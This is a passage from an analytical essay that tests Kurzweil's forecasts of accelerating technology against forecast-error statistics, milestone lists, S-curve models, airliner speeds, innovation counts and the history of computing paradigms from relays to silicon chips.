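Two forecasters are a small sample, but *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy et al., 2013) compared six forecasting formulas on 62 technologies. One was a general version of Moore's law, in which a product's cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Another was Wright's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes the paper's conclusion that Wright's law forecast best and Moore's law did nearly as well.

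Moore's law and Wright's law are hard to tell apart. If production grows exponentially, total output doubles at regular intervals, and Wright's law then gives the same steady yearly fall in cost as Moore's. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one law predicted too much progress, the other usually did too, and by a similar amount. If production stopped growing, their forecasts would diverge, because only Wright's law would predict a slowdown.

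Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how far such forecasts can go wrong by making them from many dates in the past. At each date, they calculated a technology's trend over the previous five years, extended it by up to 20 years, and compared the result with what happened. They made about 6,400 forecasts this way for 53 technologies, from transistors to beer.

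They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a trend. Each year the cost falls by the usual percentage plus or minus a random shock, and the next year starts from wherever the shock left it. A forecast therefore has two sources of error. The shocks pile up, and the forecaster has measured the trend itself imperfectly, which matters more the further the line runs. The standard deviation of the error, in natural logarithms, is

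K × √(A/(1 + θ²)), with A = −2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)

Here K is the size of a typical yearly shock, m is the number of past yearly changes, and τ is the number of years ahead. The last term, τ²/m, comes from error in measuring the trend. θ is how much of one year's shock carries over into the next, and Farmer and Lafond found that θ = 0.63 matched the errors across all their technologies.

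Their transistor data illustrate the size of the error. Transistor costs fell by 0.50 a year in natural logarithms, a halving every 1.4 years, with K = 0.24 and 38 years of data, so m = 37. Extending the trend 18 years, from 2005 to 2023, gives a fall of e⁹, or 8,100-fold. A is 68.9 and the standard deviation is 1.69. About 95 percent of outcomes should lie within two standard deviations, which is 3.37, or a factor of 29 either way. The forecast is therefore a fall of between 280-fold and 240,000-fold.

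A transistor is only one part of a computer, so this is not a forecast of price-performance, but the comparison is still useful. Kurzweil's formula predicted a 220,000-fold improvement between 2005 and 2023, close to the upper end of the range. In his own later data, the improvement was 11,200-fold, close to the middle. On a trend this steep, that gap is less than seven years of progress, so a forecast of computing power can miss by a large factor and still give a date only a few years off.

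Transistors were also unusually predictable for such a fast-improving technology, since the technologies that improved fastest generally had the largest shocks. For memory chips, whose costs fell almost as quickly, the same calculation gives a factor of about 210 either way. The forecasts had no significant bias up to 11 years ahead, but beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

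Farmer and Lafond also tried longer stretches of past data, up to 16 years, and the forecasts improved about as much as they should if each technology's trend were constant. That supports extending a plain exponential for a decade or two but leaves open what happens over a century. They note that long-term studies of computing by Nordhaus and by Nagy and colleagues found faster-than-exponential growth, and suggest that a constant rate may be a reasonable approximation only for periods of 50 years or less.

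Forecasting 2045 from 2005 means looking 40 years ahead, twice as far as Farmer and Lafond tested. If their formula still held at that distance, the range for transistors would widen to a factor of about 400 either way, or 12 years of progress. Even that range may be too narrow, because the method covers only technologies that were clearly improving. Of the 66 technologies they started with, they excluded 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive.

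## Which trends are plotted and which are left out

Kurzweil's case for acceleration covers much more than computers. His chart "Countdown to Singularity", early in *The Singularity Is Near*, runs from the origin of life through agriculture, writing and printing to the computer. For each event, the horizontal axis shows the number of years before the present, and the vertical axis shows the number of years until the next event. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line. The gaps shrink from hundreds of millions of years in early evolution to thousands of years between agriculture and the wheel, and to decades between the telephone and the computer.

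The milestone chart depends even more than the computing chart on who chose the points, because milestones don't have a speed and a price as old computers do.

### How a steady history can look like acceleration

Suppose that important inventions had come at a perfectly steady rate, one every ten years for 10,000 years. A complete list would have 1,000 entries, and on Kurzweil's axes they would form a horizontal line, because every gap is ten years. But nobody writes complete lists. A historian today remembers recent inventions in more detail than ancient ones, and might choose these ten:

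| Years ago | Years until the next event on the list | Gap as a share of the event's age |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 3,000 | 60% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| 500 | 300 | 60% |
| 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 50 | 30 | 60% |
| 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 10 | None yet | |

The gaps shrink 500-fold although the inventions came at a constant rate. Each gap is about half the event's age, so plotting gap against age on two logarithmic axes gives a straight line. The line ends today only because the historian counts back from today. A historian with the same habits in 1900 would have listed events from 1890, 1880, 1850 and 1800, and the line would have ended in 1900.

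The axes also make any other pattern unlikely. The gap between an event and the next one on a list can't be longer than the first event's age, so no point can lie above the diagonal. On a chart that runs from billions of years down to decades, a point looks close to the diagonal if the gap is at least a tenth of the event's age. Only a list with many closely spaced ancient events would look very different.

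Selective memory probably doesn't explain the whole chart. It is hard to believe that single-celled life went through changes as large as the invention of writing every few thousand years for two billion years. Some acceleration between early evolution and human history is surely real, but the chart can't show how much, or whether it continued within the history of technology. To test for selective memory, one could plot the milestones in an encyclopedia from 1900 and see whether they form a similar line that ends in 1900.

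The blogger Kevin Drum, who otherwise accepted Kurzweil's argument about AI, noticed that the chart stopped about thirty years before the book came out. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), he extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied by email that the chart only shows past acceleration and that nobody can validly extend it. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), Kurzweil called Drum's extension "utterly invalid" and wrote that a trend line can be extended only if the time axis is an ordinary one and technologies are available to continue the trend.

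He is right about the mathematics. If the gap after each event is half the event's age, each event is half as old as the one before, and infinitely many events fit in before the present. This puts a finite-time singularity at whatever date the chart is drawn. The "Countdown" therefore can't predict a future date, and Kurzweil bases his 2045 date mainly on computer hardware. He suggested a better chart from the same book, which shows how quickly people adopted the telephone, television and the cell phone. That chart has an ordinary time axis but covers only communication technologies.

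### Lanier's objection

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his work on virtual reality, saw an earlier version of the countdown when he and Kurzweil spoke at the same event in Atlanta in 2000. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2001), he asked whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" by choosing points that fit the curves he wanted. Kurzweil's slides put the Cambrian explosion and modern technology on one curve, as if they were the same kind of thing.

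Lanier showed that the same method easily produces other conclusions. A pessimist could list Sputnik, Apollo, the space shuttle and the failed Mars missions of the late 1990s, and predict the end of space exploration. A more hopeful curve could plot social progress through the American Revolution, the Civil War, women's suffrage, the civil rights movement and the movements of the 1960s, which came at shrinking intervals and seemed headed for a singularity in about 1969. Lanier remembers the disappointment when it didn't happen. He considers such trends real but local, because something interrupts them, they run out of room, or other processes absorb their effects.

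His examples show that a curve through chosen milestones is weak evidence, but not that Kurzweil chose his milestones to get the result. Kurzweil defended his curve by plotting lists that other people had compiled, including ones from the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. He counted fifteen sources, and they showed the same pattern.

This addresses the suspicion that Kurzweil invented the pattern, but not the problem of selective memory, because all the lists were compiled in retrospect from roughly the same date.

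### Modis's milestones

Most of this evidence came from Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster. Critics had told him that his first list of 20 milestones might be biased, so he looked for other lists. *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002) combined 13 lists containing 302 dates into 28 "canonical" milestones. These run from the Big Bang to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which he dated to 1995.

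Every gap in the canonical list except the last is between 35 and 75 percent of the milestone's age, much as in the made-up list. Modis's method makes this pattern likely. He sorted the dates into periods that get longer by a roughly constant factor going back in time, and took one milestone from each. Milestones chosen this way will be roughly evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, almost regardless of the events. Modis says he chose the periods to match clusters he had already seen in the data, which weakens the objection but doesn't remove it.

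Sagan's list is the only one of the 13 that has independent dates for events over the whole range, and its recent entries show no acceleration. Sagan compressed the history of the universe into one calendar year, so each second represents about 475 years. The last 11 entries, from the first dynasties of Egypt to the present, are all 400 or 500 years apart. Modis recognized that this spacing comes from the calendar, but it still shows how much the pattern depends on a list's purpose.

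To turn the milestones into a forecast, Modis assumed that all of them were equally important. He defined importance as the complexity that a milestone adds, multiplied by the time until the next one. If importance is constant, a milestone with a 50-year gap after it adds twice as much complexity as one with a 100-year gap. He then fitted two curves to the complexity added by each milestone. One was an exponential. The other was a bell curve,

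Ma/[(1 + e^(−a(x − x₀)))(1 + e^(a(x − x₀)))]

where x is the milestone's number, x₀ is the peak, and M and a set the height and width.

The exponential predicted a gap of 13.4 years between milestones after 1995, then gaps of 6.3, 3.0, 1.4 and so on. These add up to about 25 years, so the exponential implied infinitely many milestones by around 2020. The bell curve peaked in about 1990 and predicted longer gaps of 38, 45 and 69 years. Modis preferred the bell curve because it fitted slightly better and because the exponential's prediction seemed absurd.

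The better fit depends largely on the gap between the cluster around 1950 (nuclear energy, the transistor and the structure of DNA) and the internet. Modis put it at 45 years, while the exponential implied about 28. If he had dated the internet to 1983, when it adopted its present protocols, most of that difference would have disappeared.

Kurzweil used these data in his first chapter. Modis objected in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that two of the lists were not independent of the rest. One was his own, and the other came from the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, who had supplied it without dates, so Modis added them. Another list was a biology professor's class assignment from the web, and Kurzweil's fifteenth "source" was Modis's average of 13 of the others. Modis rejected the singularity mainly because he believes all natural growth eventually levels off. He admitted that the data were too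 uncertain for anyone to take either fit seriously, a caution that applies to his own forecast as much as to Kurzweil's.

The years since then favour Modis, with some reservations. The exponential predicted five milestones between 2009 and 2021, and Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, counted none. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, then accepted AI as a milestone comparable to the internet and dated it to 2023. The resulting gap of 28 years is about twice as long as the exponential predicted and ten years shorter than the bell curve predicted. But Modis decides what counts as a milestone, and somebody else might have added the smartphone or gene editing.

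His revised data are not much more reliable. The new list starts with the domestication of fire, which he now dates to 700,000 years ago instead of 325,000. He emailed more than a hundred Nobel laureates for suggestions, but the list of 25 milestones he added came from ChatGPT, and he checked and edited it himself. The next milestone is now due around 2050.

### The speed of passenger aircraft

Plotting measured trends avoids having to decide what counts as a milestone, but someone still has to choose the trends. Critics often accuse Kurzweil of cherry-picking them. One reader of *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* replied, reasonably, that the charge isn't much use without specific cases. Aircraft speed is a good example, because it looked exponential for fifty years.

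| Entered airline service | Aircraft | Approximate cruising speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1926 | Ford Trimotor | 170 km/h |
| 1936 | Douglas DC-3 | 300 km/h |
| 1958 | Boeing 707 | 900 km/h |
| 1970 | Boeing 747 | 900 km/h |
| 1976 | Concorde | 2,150 km/h |
| 2011 | Boeing 787 | 900 km/h |

Airliner cruising speed doubled every 13 years from the Trimotor to the 707. Extending that trend from 1958 gives 2,300 km/h for 1976, and Concorde came within 7 percent of that. Extending it to 2026 gives about 31,000 km/h, faster than a satellite in low orbit. But no airline has flown passengers faster than sound since Concorde retired in 2003, and new airliners fly about as fast as the 707 did.

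The limit on airliner speed was mostly economic. Air resistance rises steeply near the speed of sound, so Concorde used far more fuel per passenger than a 747, and its sonic boom largely confined supersonic flight to the oceans. A chart of record speeds that followed Kurzweil's best-machine rule would not show that airliners returned to subsonic speeds.

A chart of cost per passenger-kilometre instead of speed would show decades of further progress after 1958. A defender of acceleration can therefore plot cost while a critic plots speed, both using accurate data.

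The economist John Quiggin found the same contrast in everyday life. In *Singularity review repost*, he wrote that technological change outside computing and communications had "slowed to a crawl". Americans spent more time in their cars than a generation earlier, often at lower speeds, and a haircut took as long as it had a century before. His copy of Kurzweil's book took six weeks to reach him in Australia, as long as it would have taken in his great-grandfather's day. He noted that believers in the singularity usually answer that future technology will make such limits irrelevant. For example, slow cars won't matter if people can upload their minds and send them at the speed of light. But that answer assumes the singularity will happen, so it can't be evidence for it.

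### Counting innovations per head

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, concluded that innovation as a whole was slowing. Huebner (2005), in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, took 7,198 events since the Dark Ages from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each year by the world's population. The result peaked in 1873 and fell through the twentieth century. His fitted curve is

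r = 15.11 × P^0.3078 × exp(−0.00001732 × [P^0.3078 × (t − 1832)]²)

where r is the number of innovations a year per billion people, P is the population in billions and t is the year. Huebner calculated that by 2004 humanity had reached 85 percent of the economic limit of technology, and that it would reach 90 percent in 2018 and 95 percent in 2038. In 2024 the rate per head would fall below the highest rate of the Dark Ages.

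The limit comes from fitting a bell curve, because the area under any bell curve is finite. A curve that fell and then levelled off above zero would imply no limit.

Dividing by population also changes the trend. Multiplying the formula by the population, P, gives the total number of innovations a year, which rises from a little over 20 in 1873 to about 40 around 1980, then falls to about 34 in 2004. Technology was therefore still changing faster in 2004 than in 1873, even though there were fewer innovations per person. These totals don't fit exponential growth well, but they don't show a return to the Dark Ages either, and Huebner told New Scientist that he wasn't predicting one.

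World population may be the wrong denominator for measuring the rate of innovation. In *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026) used language models to collect innovations from Wikipedia and found them far more geographically concentrated than people. A few countries produced over half the total through much of history. Rapid population growth elsewhere can therefore lower the number of innovations per person worldwide, even if inventors are as productive as ever. Huebner saw this problem and also counted US patents per US resident, which peaked in 1916.

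John Smart, the president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, answered the patent count by pointing out that newer data brought patents per head back to 95 percent of their peak (Bailey 2005, *Creative Accounting*). The rate has since passed that peak. US residents received more than 150,000 patents in 2019, or about 500 per million people, compared with fewer than 400 at the peak on Huebner's chart. However, patent law has changed so much that patents from 1916 and 2019 are hardly comparable.

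Smart's larger objection was that the count misses progress inside existing products. The automobile appears once in a history of technology, but a Toyota Prius has very different machinery from a Model T. In *Entering a dark age of innovation* (Adler 2005), the New Scientist article on the dispute, Smart adds that computers increasingly do the innovating, in steps too small and abstract for people to notice. Huebner replied that anything historians of technology don't notice is probably minor. Smart's objection is plausible, but it needs a separate measure of the hidden progress, because without one any slowdown could be counted as unseen acceleration.

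Huebner's data reflect more than a single publisher's judgment. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* reports that the researcher Woodley compared Huebner's rates with three other indices in 2012 and found that they agreed well, with a correlation of 0.865 for one. But historians may need decades to recognize which recent inventions matter, which would make recent rates look too low in every such index. This bias could therefore be the opposite of the one in the milestone lists.

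Kurzweil dismissed Huebner's list as arbitrary, with "no basis as a measure of innovation". The same objection applies to the events on his own "Countdown". In the same article, Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, more usefully suggested following measurable capabilities, such as transport speed, bandwidth and the cost of computing. He added that some of these had grown exponentially and some had not.

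### Does the law cover only information technology?

Kurzweil can accept the airliner example because he now ties exponential growth to information technologies. His 2006 reply lists price-performance, capacity and bandwidth as the quantities that grow exponentially, but not aircraft speed.

Kurzweil did not always limit the law of accelerating returns to information technologies. In his 2001 essay he applied it to all technology and to evolution in general, and said that people could measure it most precisely in information technologies. That difference in measurement doesn't exempt aircraft from the law. Airliner speeds had already been flat for four decades by 2001, so the later restriction to information technologies can't count as a successful prediction.

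Restricting the law to information technologies also removes most of the "Countdown". Printing and writing might count as information technologies, but agriculture and the wheel do not. Including them as evidence for the law would mean also including the stalled progress of aircraft as evidence against it.

Kurzweil did not restrict himself to computing from the start, but there is good independent reason to treat it as special. Richard Albright's *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002) reports that about 80 percent of the forecasts Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967 on computers and communication proved correct, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright concluded that the steady trends in computing were already visible in 1967. Koh and Magee likewise found that information technology improved much faster than energy technology.

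The set of technologies the law covers changes over time. Quiggin notes that around 1990, the yearly rate of progress in the kinds of communications that could go digital jumped from 4 or 5 percent to about 70 percent. If a technology counts only once it starts to improve exponentially, the law is true by definition. It can be tested only if the technologies it covers are specified in advance.

### What a fair test would require

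A fair test of the claim that technology accelerates would start with a list of technologies compiled before anyone knew how they would turn out. An industrial catalogue from 1950 would do, because its compilers could not have known that transistors would flourish and airliners would stop getting faster. The researcher would choose one measure for each technology, such as speed or cost per passenger-kilometre for aircraft, and keep to it. Technologies that stalled or disappeared would stay in the sample. The researcher would check for every technology whether the doubling time in calendar years had become shorter, and report the share for which it had.

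Albright judged forecasts more than thirty years after they were published, but he scored whether particular inventions had arrived, not whether growth had sped up. Farmer and Lafond did measure growth, but they excluded 13 technologies that would have to count as failures in a test of acceleration.

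## Whether a new technology always takes over

Kurzweil's forecasts depend heavily on his claim that a new computing paradigm takes over whenever an old one stalls. If none did, the trend would end when silicon chips stopped improving. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil describes each paradigm, including Moore's law, as an S-curve, in which growth starts out exponential, then slows and levels off.

### How S-curves can add up to an exponential

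The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic,

X(t) = M/(1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

where M is the ceiling, t₀ is the date at which growth is halfway to the ceiling, and α sets the steepness. Growth is nearly exponential at first. It slows because its speed depends on how much growth remains as well as on how much has already taken place.

Suppose three technologies follow such curves. Each has a ceiling ten times as high as the one before and reaches its halfway point ten years later. The table uses α = 0.46, so each curve starts out growing a hundredfold per decade.

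| Year | Curve 1 (ceiling 100) | Curve 2 (ceiling 1,000) | Curve 3 (ceiling 10,000) | Total | Growth over the decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 10 | 1 | 61 | |
| 20 | 99 | 500 | 99 | 698 | 11-fold |
| 30 | 100 | 990 | 5,000 | 6,090 | 9-fold |
| 40 | 100 | 1,000 | 9,901 | 11,001 | 1.8-fold |
| 50 | 100 | 1,000 | 9,999 | 11,099 | 1.01-fold |

The total grows a hundredfold from year 10 to year 30, and it would look almost straight on a logarithmic chart. It then flattens because there is no fourth curve to continue the growth.

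The stretch is straight only if each new technology arrives on time and raises the ceiling by a similar factor. If curve 3 came ten years late, the total would only double between years 20 and 30. If it came on time but had a ceiling of 2,000, the total would grow 3.4-fold in that decade. Double exponential growth would require the replacements to come ever sooner or raise the ceiling by ever larger factors.

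Many writers outside the singularity debate accept this picture of the past. *The real cost of sequencing*, an article on computing for genetics, describes the chip industry's long exponential trends as several S-curves on top of one another. In *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, Burg and Ausubel (2021) tested the idea on the densest chip that Fairchild or Intel sold in each year from 1959 to 2013. They counted transistors per square millimetre, because a count per chip also rises when the chip gets bigger.

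A sum of S-curves fitted the data better than two exponentials joined in 1973, with doubling times of 17 and 33 months, even after a penalty for the S-curves' extra parameters. The best fit had six S-curves, or waves. In a typical wave, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly changed for three or more. Burg and Ausubel link the waves to particular inventions, such as the silicon gate around 1971 and the ultraviolet lasers that chipmakers adopted in the 1990s to print circuits.

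In their estimates, each ceiling is 8 to 22 times as high as the one before, and the halfway points are 6 to 11 years apart. Chip density therefore met both conditions for half a century. The exact number of waves is less certain because their procedure used flat stretches to divide the data. With one chip per year from one company, a flat stretch may only reflect the timing of product launches.

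All six waves lie inside Kurzweil's fifth paradigm. They help his case by adding five successful handovers to his four, but they also show how much the number of paradigms depends on how finely someone divides the history.

### The four handovers

The actual handovers were less orderly than Kurzweil's account implies.

| Handover | Years in which people built new machines of both kinds | Main limit of the old technology | Had the old technology stalled? |
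|---|---|---|---|
| Electromechanical devices to relays | 1939 to about 1970 | Wheels and shafts that wear and jam; an operator who enters each number | It had improved slowly for decades |
| Relays to vacuum tubes | 1943 to the 1950s | A metal contact needs milliseconds to move | No |
| Vacuum tubes to transistors | 1953 to about 1960 | Heat, size and burnt-out tubes | No |
| Transistors to integrated circuits | 1961 to about 1970 | Thousands of parts to wire together by hand | Partly |

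A relay is a switch that an electromagnet opens and closes. Telegraph engineers had used relays since the nineteenth century, and by the 1930s telephone exchanges were full of them. George Stibitz of Bell Laboratories used telephone relays to build a calculator for complex numbers, which was working by 1940. In Germany, Zuse turned to relays because the metal parts of his mechanical Z1 kept jamming, but the relay was already a century old. Desk calculators with motors and gears stayed on sale until electronic ones replaced them around 1970.

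Relays had barely entered computing when vacuum tubes overtook them. Lee de Forest had invented the amplifying tube in 1906, and the radio industry made them by the million. A tube has no moving parts, so it can switch about a thousand times as fast as a relay. The British codebreaking machine Colossus used tubes from the end of 1943, only two years after Zuse finished his relay-based Z3. Nordhaus's ratings rise nearly 600-fold in the five years from the Z3 to ENIAC, a sudden jump rather than the continuation of a trend.

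The transistor came even earlier in the life of the technology it replaced. Bell Laboratories demonstrated it in December 1947, six months before the first stored-program tube computer ran a program. The company wanted a better amplifier and switch for its telephone network. Tube computers then improved quickly for another decade, as Koomey and colleagues' efficiency data show. IBM was still introducing large tube computers in the late 1950s.

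Integrated circuits fit Kurzweil's account best. By the late 1950s engineers could design circuits with far more transistors than anyone could reliably solder together. Jack Kilby at Texas Instruments and Robert Noyce at Fairchild both looked for a way around this and found it in 1958 and 1959. Progress in efficiency had also slowed while computers used discrete transistors. But an integrated circuit still computes with transistors, so manufacturers kept the same kind of switch and changed how they made and connected it.

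In at least three of the four cases, the replacement already existed or was well under way before the old technology reached its limits. This partly supports Kurzweil, because progress did not depend on someone inventing a solution in an emergency. But it also means that the past transitions don't show that a stall causes a replacement to be developed. Relays, tubes and transistors all came from the telegraph, telephone and radio industries, which had their own reasons to pay for them.

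Four successful handovers are weak evidence that a new technology always takes over. If each handover had the same independent 50 percent chance of success, four in a row would still happen one time in sixteen. Even at 47 percent, the probability of four successes would be about 5 percent. The sample is also biased, since people draw charts of paradigms for computing because its handovers worked. Airliners went from propellers to jets on schedule, but the next handover, to supersonic flight, failed.

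Even when a new technology does take over, progress may not continue at the old pace. In Nordhaus's data, growth in computing per dollar kept slowing from the mid-1960s to the mid-1980s, while integrated circuits were taking over.

### Modis's ceiling

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) argues that nothing in nature grows exponentially for long. He says growth that looks exponential always turns out to be the early part of an S-curve, and he thinks we can estimate how much growth remains.

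Modis's estimate has a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound comes from the logistic formula. When growth has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the original exponential is 1 + p/(1 − p) times as high as the S-curve. At 13 percent of the ceiling, the gap is 15 percent, which Modis thinks most people would notice. A trend that still looks exponential must therefore have at least a sevenfold increase ahead of it.

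The upper bound comes from the claim that a process can't seriously affect society until it has reached roughly a tenth of its ceiling. Modis compares a process below that level to a tree seedling that a rabbit might eat. In the early 1930s, when cars had replaced horses, American oil production had reached about 7 percent of its eventual total, so the ceiling was 14 times as high. From this and similar cases, he concludes that the trends in Kurzweil's book will level off at between 7 and 14 times their present level. In 2006 he had allowed a factor of up to 32 for transistors and up to 100 for other trends.

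The lower bound is sound if growth is logistic. The upper bound is much weaker, because a technology's effect on society depends on what people can do with it, and this has no fixed relation to its ceiling. Personal computers had clearly changed office work by 1989, when Intel's newest processor had 1.2 million transistors. Modis's rule would have put the ceiling at 17 million at most, and Intel passed that within about ten years.

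Modis also made specific forecasts in 2012, and most of them have since failed.

| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a chip | Less than 8 times the current number, with a ceiling by the late 2020s | Nvidia's largest chip went from 7.1 billion in 2012 to 80 billion in 2022, an 11-fold increase |
| Internet users outside the US and EU | 33 percent of the population in ten years, then a pause | About 65 percent in 2024 |
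| US economic output | Progressively slower growth from 2013 | 31 percent growth in 2013–2024, against 22 percent in the previous eleven years |
| Time between versions of Windows | Shrinking, as the series approaches its end in the late 2020s | Windows 10 went six years without a successor, longer than any version before it |

The chip comparison is imperfect because Modis used Intel's processors, and Intel stopped publishing transistor counts in 2014. The internet figure is based on the International Telecommunication Union's estimate of 5.5 billion users worldwide. Modis was right that growth in transistor counts would slow, but the count still passed his ceiling. Nvidia's transistor counts took almost three years to double over those ten years.

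Modis's own work shows why ceilings are hard to estimate. He fitted an S-curve to world population in the twentieth century and got a ceiling of about 9 billion. When he used the past two thousand years instead, the ceiling was 1.75 trillion, to be reached around 2700. He suggests that both could be right, with the first curve as one step in a much larger one. If so, someone who sees growth slowing can't tell whether it is approaching the final ceiling or only the end of a step.

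Kurzweil makes nearly the same point in his reply, which the publisher printed with Modis's chapter. He agrees that each paradigm follows an S-curve and says he wrote so in five places in his book. He argues that population, car accidents and AIDS cases are irrelevant because his law covers only information technologies, whose price-performance spans many paradigms. In the 2001 essay he had already contrasted computing with rabbits in Australia, which multiply until they run out of food. The corresponding resources for technology are better tools and human ingenuity, which he considers practically unlimited for this century.

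Modis answers that a series of S-curves can itself follow a larger S-curve, which he calls an envelope. For example, chemists discovered the stable elements in four bursts over three centuries, until there were no more to find. Kurzweil dismisses envelopes as irrelevant, yet he and Modis both accept that computing has a limit and disagree about how high it is. Kurzweil calculates from the physics of matter and energy that computing can still improve trillions-fold before reaching it.

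Modis finds the envelope by looking at how long each step lasts. Steps should lengthen until the middle of the envelope and then shorten. He used this method for his Windows forecast, but it gives no clear sign that chips are nearing their limit. In Burg and Ausubel's data, the time a wave took to grow from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling was 6.1, 5.5, 7.5, 5.3, 4.9 and 9.5 years. The last wave was the longest, which by Modis's rule would put chips no further than the middle of their envelope. Burg and Ausubel got a gloomier result by drawing a single S-curve through the midpoints of the six waves. The curve levels off after one or two more waves, though they call this analysis speculative, and six points are very few for such a curve. Their sixth wave ends at about 10 million transistors per square millimetre. Nvidia's H100 of 2022 has almost 100 million per square millimetre, so one more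 wave has probably come already.

Vinge, who also commented on the chapter, thought the critical question was how much computing and software superhuman intelligence requires, and whether progress will get that far. A trend that eventually levels off could still pass that point first, so Modis would need to show both that a ceiling exists and that it is too low for superhuman intelligence.

### The forecast of a sixth paradigm

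Kurzweil predicted in 2001 that Moore's law would end by 2019 because transistor features would by then be a few atoms wide and chipmakers could not make them any smaller. He called it obvious that the next paradigm would be three-dimensional circuits, since chips are flat while the brain is three-dimensional. His main example was the carbon nanotube, a rolled-up sheet of carbon atoms that can act as a transistor. He expected a cubic inch of nanotube circuitry to be a million times more powerful than a human brain. In 2003 he said this paradigm, the sixth, would be three-dimensional molecular computing, preferably with nanotubes.

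The date was too early. Apple's phone processor had 8.5 billion transistors in 2019 and 19 billion in 2023, on a chip of nearly the same size. At that rate, the count doubles about every three and a half years, so one could say that Moore's law had ended if it requires a doubling every two years. But printing was still producing denser chips, and chipmakers' plans for the rest of the 2020s still rely on it.

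Nanotube computing has advanced much less than he expected. Researchers at Stanford built the first nanotube computer in 2013, with 178 transistors. A group at MIT built a 16-bit processor with more than 14,000 in 2019, and a group at Peking University built a 3,000-transistor chip for neural networks in 2024. The MIT processor had about as many transistors as commercial silicon chips of the late 1970s. Nvidia's H100 has nearly six million times as many as the MIT processor, a gap of more than 22 doublings.

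Nanotubes are hard to build circuits from, partly because about a third of them normally come out metallic. Metallic tubes conduct all the time, so they can't work as switches, and even a tiny proportion of them ruins a large circuit. Manufacturers would also have to lay down billions of tubes in neat, dense rows. Meanwhile silicon, with decades of factories and expertise behind it, has kept improving, so a newcomer has more to catch up with.

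Other materials are at a similar stage. In 2025 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported a 32-bit processor made from molybdenum disulfide, a semiconductor that forms sheets three atoms thick. It had 5,900 transistors and ran at kilohertz speeds, about a million times slower than a commercial processor. In 2001 Kurzweil also listed optical, DNA and quantum computing as candidates. Data centres use light to move data but still calculate with electronics. Quantum computers are expected to bring large gains only on certain kinds of problem. In 2026 the leading manufacturers still made all their mainstream processors from silicon.

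### What supplied the growth instead

Clock speeds rose from about 5 megahertz in 1981 to 2 gigahertz in 2000 and then levelled off at around 3.5, because faster chips got too hot. Designers responded by putting several processors on one chip, and GPUs have many more.

Parallel processors are less useful than a faster clock because some steps have to wait for others. If a fraction s of a program must run in sequence, n processors can speed it up by at most

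1/(s + (1 − s)/n)

a rule known as Amdahl's law. When s is 10 percent, a thousand processors make the program 9.9 times as fast, and no number of them can make it more than 10 times as fast. This limit matters less when the job can grow with the machine. Neural networks are a good match for GPUs because they apply the same arithmetic to huge amounts of data. Specialized AI chips drop much of what a general-purpose processor needs and devote the space to that arithmetic.

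Building in three dimensions has become important for memory. High-bandwidth memory is a stack of chips, often eight or twelve, with wires running vertically through them. Some flash storage has more than 300 layers of memory cells. In his 2012 reply to Modis, Kurzweil cited stacked memory and image sensors as evidence that the sixth paradigm was under way. He deserves some credit, since he had listed three-dimensional silicon among the possibilities in 2001. But the circuits that calculate are still mostly a single layer of transistors. They produce more heat than memory does, and heat is hard to remove from the middle of a stack.

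Parallel and specialized chips arguably count as a new paradigm. Kurzweil defines a paradigm broadly, as a method or approach to solving a problem, and his measure of speed per dollar includes gains from better design. He also counts integrated circuits as a paradigm, although in 1960 they were a new way of making and connecting transistors, not a new kind of switch. A new way of organizing transistors may therefore qualify too.

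Kurzweil's own notes weaken this case. He explains there that his figures from 2000 on assume the type of calculation that neural networks use, which he expected to be at least a hundred times cheaper than the conventional type. He equated this saving with about six years of progress. The prediction was good, although he expected partly analog circuits and the successful chips are digital. But he had already included the saving in his curve, separately from the sixth paradigm, so counting specialized chips as the sixth paradigm too would count the same success twice.

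More importantly, the earlier replacements escaped the limits of what they replaced. Tubes eliminated the relay's moving metal part, and transistors don't burn out like tubes. But GPUs and AI chips use the same silicon transistors as ordinary processors, so they face the same problems of heat, size and manufacturing cost. If transistors stopped getting smaller and cheaper, designers could still find savings for a while, but each would be harder to repeat, because a change such as dropping from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers can be made only once.

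It therefore makes more sense to treat these chips as a late stage of the fifth paradigm. On that reading, the move to a sixth paradigm has not failed, because silicon has not yet reached its limits. But improvement in the price-performance of ordinary processors slowed in 2005 and again in 2015, with no new kind of switch ready to replace silicon. Kurzweil's account does not allow for an old technology slowing down for many years before it stops, while its successor is still in the laboratory.

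## What made chips denser and cheaper

Integrated circuits have sustained the exponential trend in computing since the 1960s, far longer than relays, tubes or discrete transistors did. For most of that time, making transistors smaller also made them cheaper and faster and reduced their power use. Part of this advantage disappeared around 2005.

### The cheapest size for a chip

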